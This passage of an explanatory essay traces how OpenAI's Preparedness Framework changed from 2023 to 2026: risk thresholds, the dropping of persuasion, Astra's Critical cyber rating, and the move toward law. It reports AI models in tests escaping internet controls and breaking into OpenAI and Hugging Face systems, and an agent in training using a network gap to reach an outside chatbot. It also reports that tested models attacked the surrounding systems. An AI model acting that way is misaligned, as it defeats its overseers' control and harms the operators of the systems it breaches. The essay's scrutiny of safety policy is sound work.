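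OpenAI lost most of its points in the Leverhulme review over the same complaint. Gray also thought a proper comparison with Anthropic would have to wait for OpenAI's policy. The reviewers disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved for its seriousness, but largely agreed on what was missing.

Publishing a policy would not have satisfied everyone. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's policy with the same British guidance in *Responsible Scaling*. Its main recommendation was that Anthropic and other companies define risk thresholds that outsiders can verify, based on the levels of risk to the public that other industries tolerate. It thought those thresholds should probably be lower than Anthropic's.

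## What became of the promises?

OpenAI (2023) published the promised policy on 18 December, 53 days after the launch post, and called it the Preparedness Framework (Beta). It contained most of what reviewers had found missing in October. OpenAI replaced it with a second version in April 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it would change the policy again.

### The first version

Under the Beta framework, OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. In cybersecurity, a model rated medium might let a professional attacker do key tasks in less than half the time. A model rated high could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help. A model rated critical could do this across all software, or invent and carry out a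 new kind of attack when given only a goal.

Each model would get one score without its safeguards and another with them. OpenAI attached three rules to the scores:

- If a model scored high or critical without safeguards, OpenAI would tighten security so that nobody could steal the model and get around its controls.
- OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards.
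- OpenAI would develop a model further only if it scored high or below with safeguards.

OpenAI would score a model "high" if it could guide someone with one undergraduate biology course through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI could go on training that model but couldn't release it until refusals, monitoring or restricted access brought the score down to "medium". If the model could guide anyone, the score would be "critical", and OpenAI would have to stop making it more capable until safeguards brought the score down to "high".

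This filled the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found in the July pledges, since test results now had consequences. To address its own worry that capabilities could jump without an increase in scale, OpenAI would repeat its tests whenever effective computing power more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. It would run them on versions of the model fine-tuned for misuse and without safeguards, much as the British government had suggested.

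OpenAI did only part of what the Leverhulme reviewers had wanted. It set thresholds, although it called them "speculative". Its safeguards were vaguer, mostly examples of what a high score "might require". It gave the more important part of a pausing policy, a condition for stopping, but no plan for warning customers and no promise to tell a government that a model had reached a threshold.

OpenAI also settled who would decide whether to release a model, which Madry had left open in his talk. The chief executive or his designee would make the final decision, and could do so without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appointed. The board could reverse the decision, and no one else could block a release that the chief executive wanted. A month earlier, the board had fired Altman and then taken him back. In May 2024 OpenAI gave the board's oversight role to a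 Safety and Security Committee of the board, which can delay a release until the company resolves the committee's safety concerns.

### The second version

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the April 2025 changes were the first since December 2023. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels and kept only high and critical. It said the lower levels "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is a slightly odd description of medium, since that level had been the limit for releasing a model.

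The new release rule required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from a High model. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say how low the risk had to be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one, especially because it covered the danger of a misaligned model inside the company. The reviewer still thought it wasn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be.

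The rule for Critical models became stricter, at least on paper. In 2023 OpenAI could keep developing such a model if it judged that safeguards had lowered the score. In 2025 it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified any, but it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

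Two other changes gave OpenAI more discretion. One let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. This has some logic, since withholding a capability achieves less once someone else has released it. But it means that the least careful frontier company could end up determining the minimum level of OpenAI's safeguards.

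OpenAI also changed its promise about outside checks. In 2023 it had promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. In 2025 it promised to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it thought a release warranted deeper testing. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This is probably closer to the original promise than anything in the 2025 version, though OpenAI agrees on the scope of each assessment and can redact confidential information.

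### The four categories, and why persuasion went

Cybersecurity was the only one of the four dangers in the launch post to keep its place unchanged. The table's last column gives the nearest heading in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements.

| October 2023 | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026 legal framework |
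|---|---|---|---|
| Individualized persuasion | Persuasion | Dropped | Harmful manipulation |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | Cyber offense |
| CBRN threats | CBRN | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological moved to research | CBRN |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Model autonomy, including AI research | AI self-improvement; ARA moved to research | Loss of control |

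OpenAI studies its "research" categories but does not formally track them. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI thought its account of how autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would cause severe harm was not mature enough yet. It moved nuclear weapons to this group partly because much of the necessary information is classified, so it could not fully study the risk on its own.

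OpenAI confirmed that it had stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that about 70% of the contest's entrants had emphasized. It explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

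The first reason works reasonably well for the old high level, because swaying elections could do enormous damage without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It works much less well for the old critical level, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI had described this in 2023 as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, and such a weapon could easily lead to thousands of deaths. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi quoted the old critical threshold and called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond too, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

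OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with ARA, but chose not to. Thirteen months later, legal requirements led it to address the subject again. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. It says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach, but notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI now has a published process for manipulation again, but not under the policy it promised in October 2023.

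### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

The rule about halting development remained hypothetical until July 2026. That month, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

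Monitoring was not running on that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Madry had worried in 2023 about a model gaining an ability that nobody notices, though he was thinking mainly of thieves and not of the model itself breaking in, as happened here.

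OpenAI then had to apply its policy to a different model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, described the response. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. New monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

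On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra was the first model the company had placed at Critical in any category. In tests with human experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws that were not part of the exercise.

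OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and cited its own tests. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also ran tests modeled on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

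These are large improvements, but about one trick in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters, monitoring and limits on access to the most advanced hacking features. The staged test results of 56% and zero are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a capable model may recognize a test.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The second version called for OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI stopped many Astra workloads but let others continue under tighter security. It could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, and that it had described the safeguards it considered necessary by the time it did. That seems defensible. But OpenAI described them in a blog post written when it was already preparing to release the model, so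 it lost much of the benefit of deciding in advance.

The December 2023 rules would have made the decision harder, because OpenAI would have had to argue that its safeguards lowered Astra's risk by two levels, from critical to medium. Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI only had to decide whether the remaining risk was small enough.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said in its August post that it "will evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress and said the framework mostly dated back to 2023.

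OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by late November. Its safety news page did not list one between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still used the three tracked categories and two levels from April 2025. By then OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two categories (biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). High in AI self-improvement means roughly that the model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

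OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the nearest thing to a replacement. It describes safeguards for research, use by employees, and public release, and a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, and has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised the document in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

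How quickly someone gives that order matters more. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, 日本時事新聞 reported, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August it had said that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this was one of those alerts, they missed the target by a wide margin. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, a longer and more costly pause than the October 2023 posts gave reason to expect.

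### The Preparedness team

Madry moved to other work in 2024, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the new head would run the technical side of the framework from within Safety Systems. Madry had presented Preparedness and Safety Systems in 2023 as separate teams with different jobs, so they were at least less separate by the end of 2025.

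In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological risk and hacking. OpenAI called the change streamlining before its planned stock market listing. The next day a spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

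Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle separate risks. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team, which is partly a question of naming. The more practical issue is who does the work that belongs to no single risk category. In 2023 OpenAI made the team responsible for looking for unknown kinds of catastrophe and sending the leadership and the board a monthly report on all the risks. Jain could coordinate that work across three leaders, but OpenAI did not say in its statement who does it.

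### From voluntary answers to law

OpenAI last reported on its summit promises as purely voluntary ones in February 2025, before a summit in Paris. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes real progress on some of the weaker answers from 2023. OpenAI had promised broad use of some method for identifying AI-generated sound and images. It now attached a record of origin to every DALL·E 3 image and every video made with Sora, although a user who wants to deceive people can remove the record. Its voice model had an audio watermark but was still a research preview. American and British government institutes had also tested its models o1-preview and o1.

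OpenAI's update on its own record was selective. It did not mention the 20% of computing power for Superalignment or the Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft. These omissions don't show that OpenAI had abandoned either one, but readers could not use the update to check those two statements from 2023.

OpenAI wrote its legal framework of May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (Senate Bill 53) and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The British request of 2023 carried no penalty, but California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking a published promise can now be a legal problem.

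By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on the US Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common testing, independent assessment and rules for reporting incidents. He also endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate qualified organizations to assess AI risks and one to regulate AI auditors. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

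Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, which is close to Sunak's 2023 complaint that companies were marking their own homework. He wanted the requirements to apply only to the handful of well-funded laboratories building the most capable models, and said Congress should not use them to restrict open weights indirectly. He called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not propose any. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper mostly about cybersecurity, said the company would share concrete proposals on pacing "soon".
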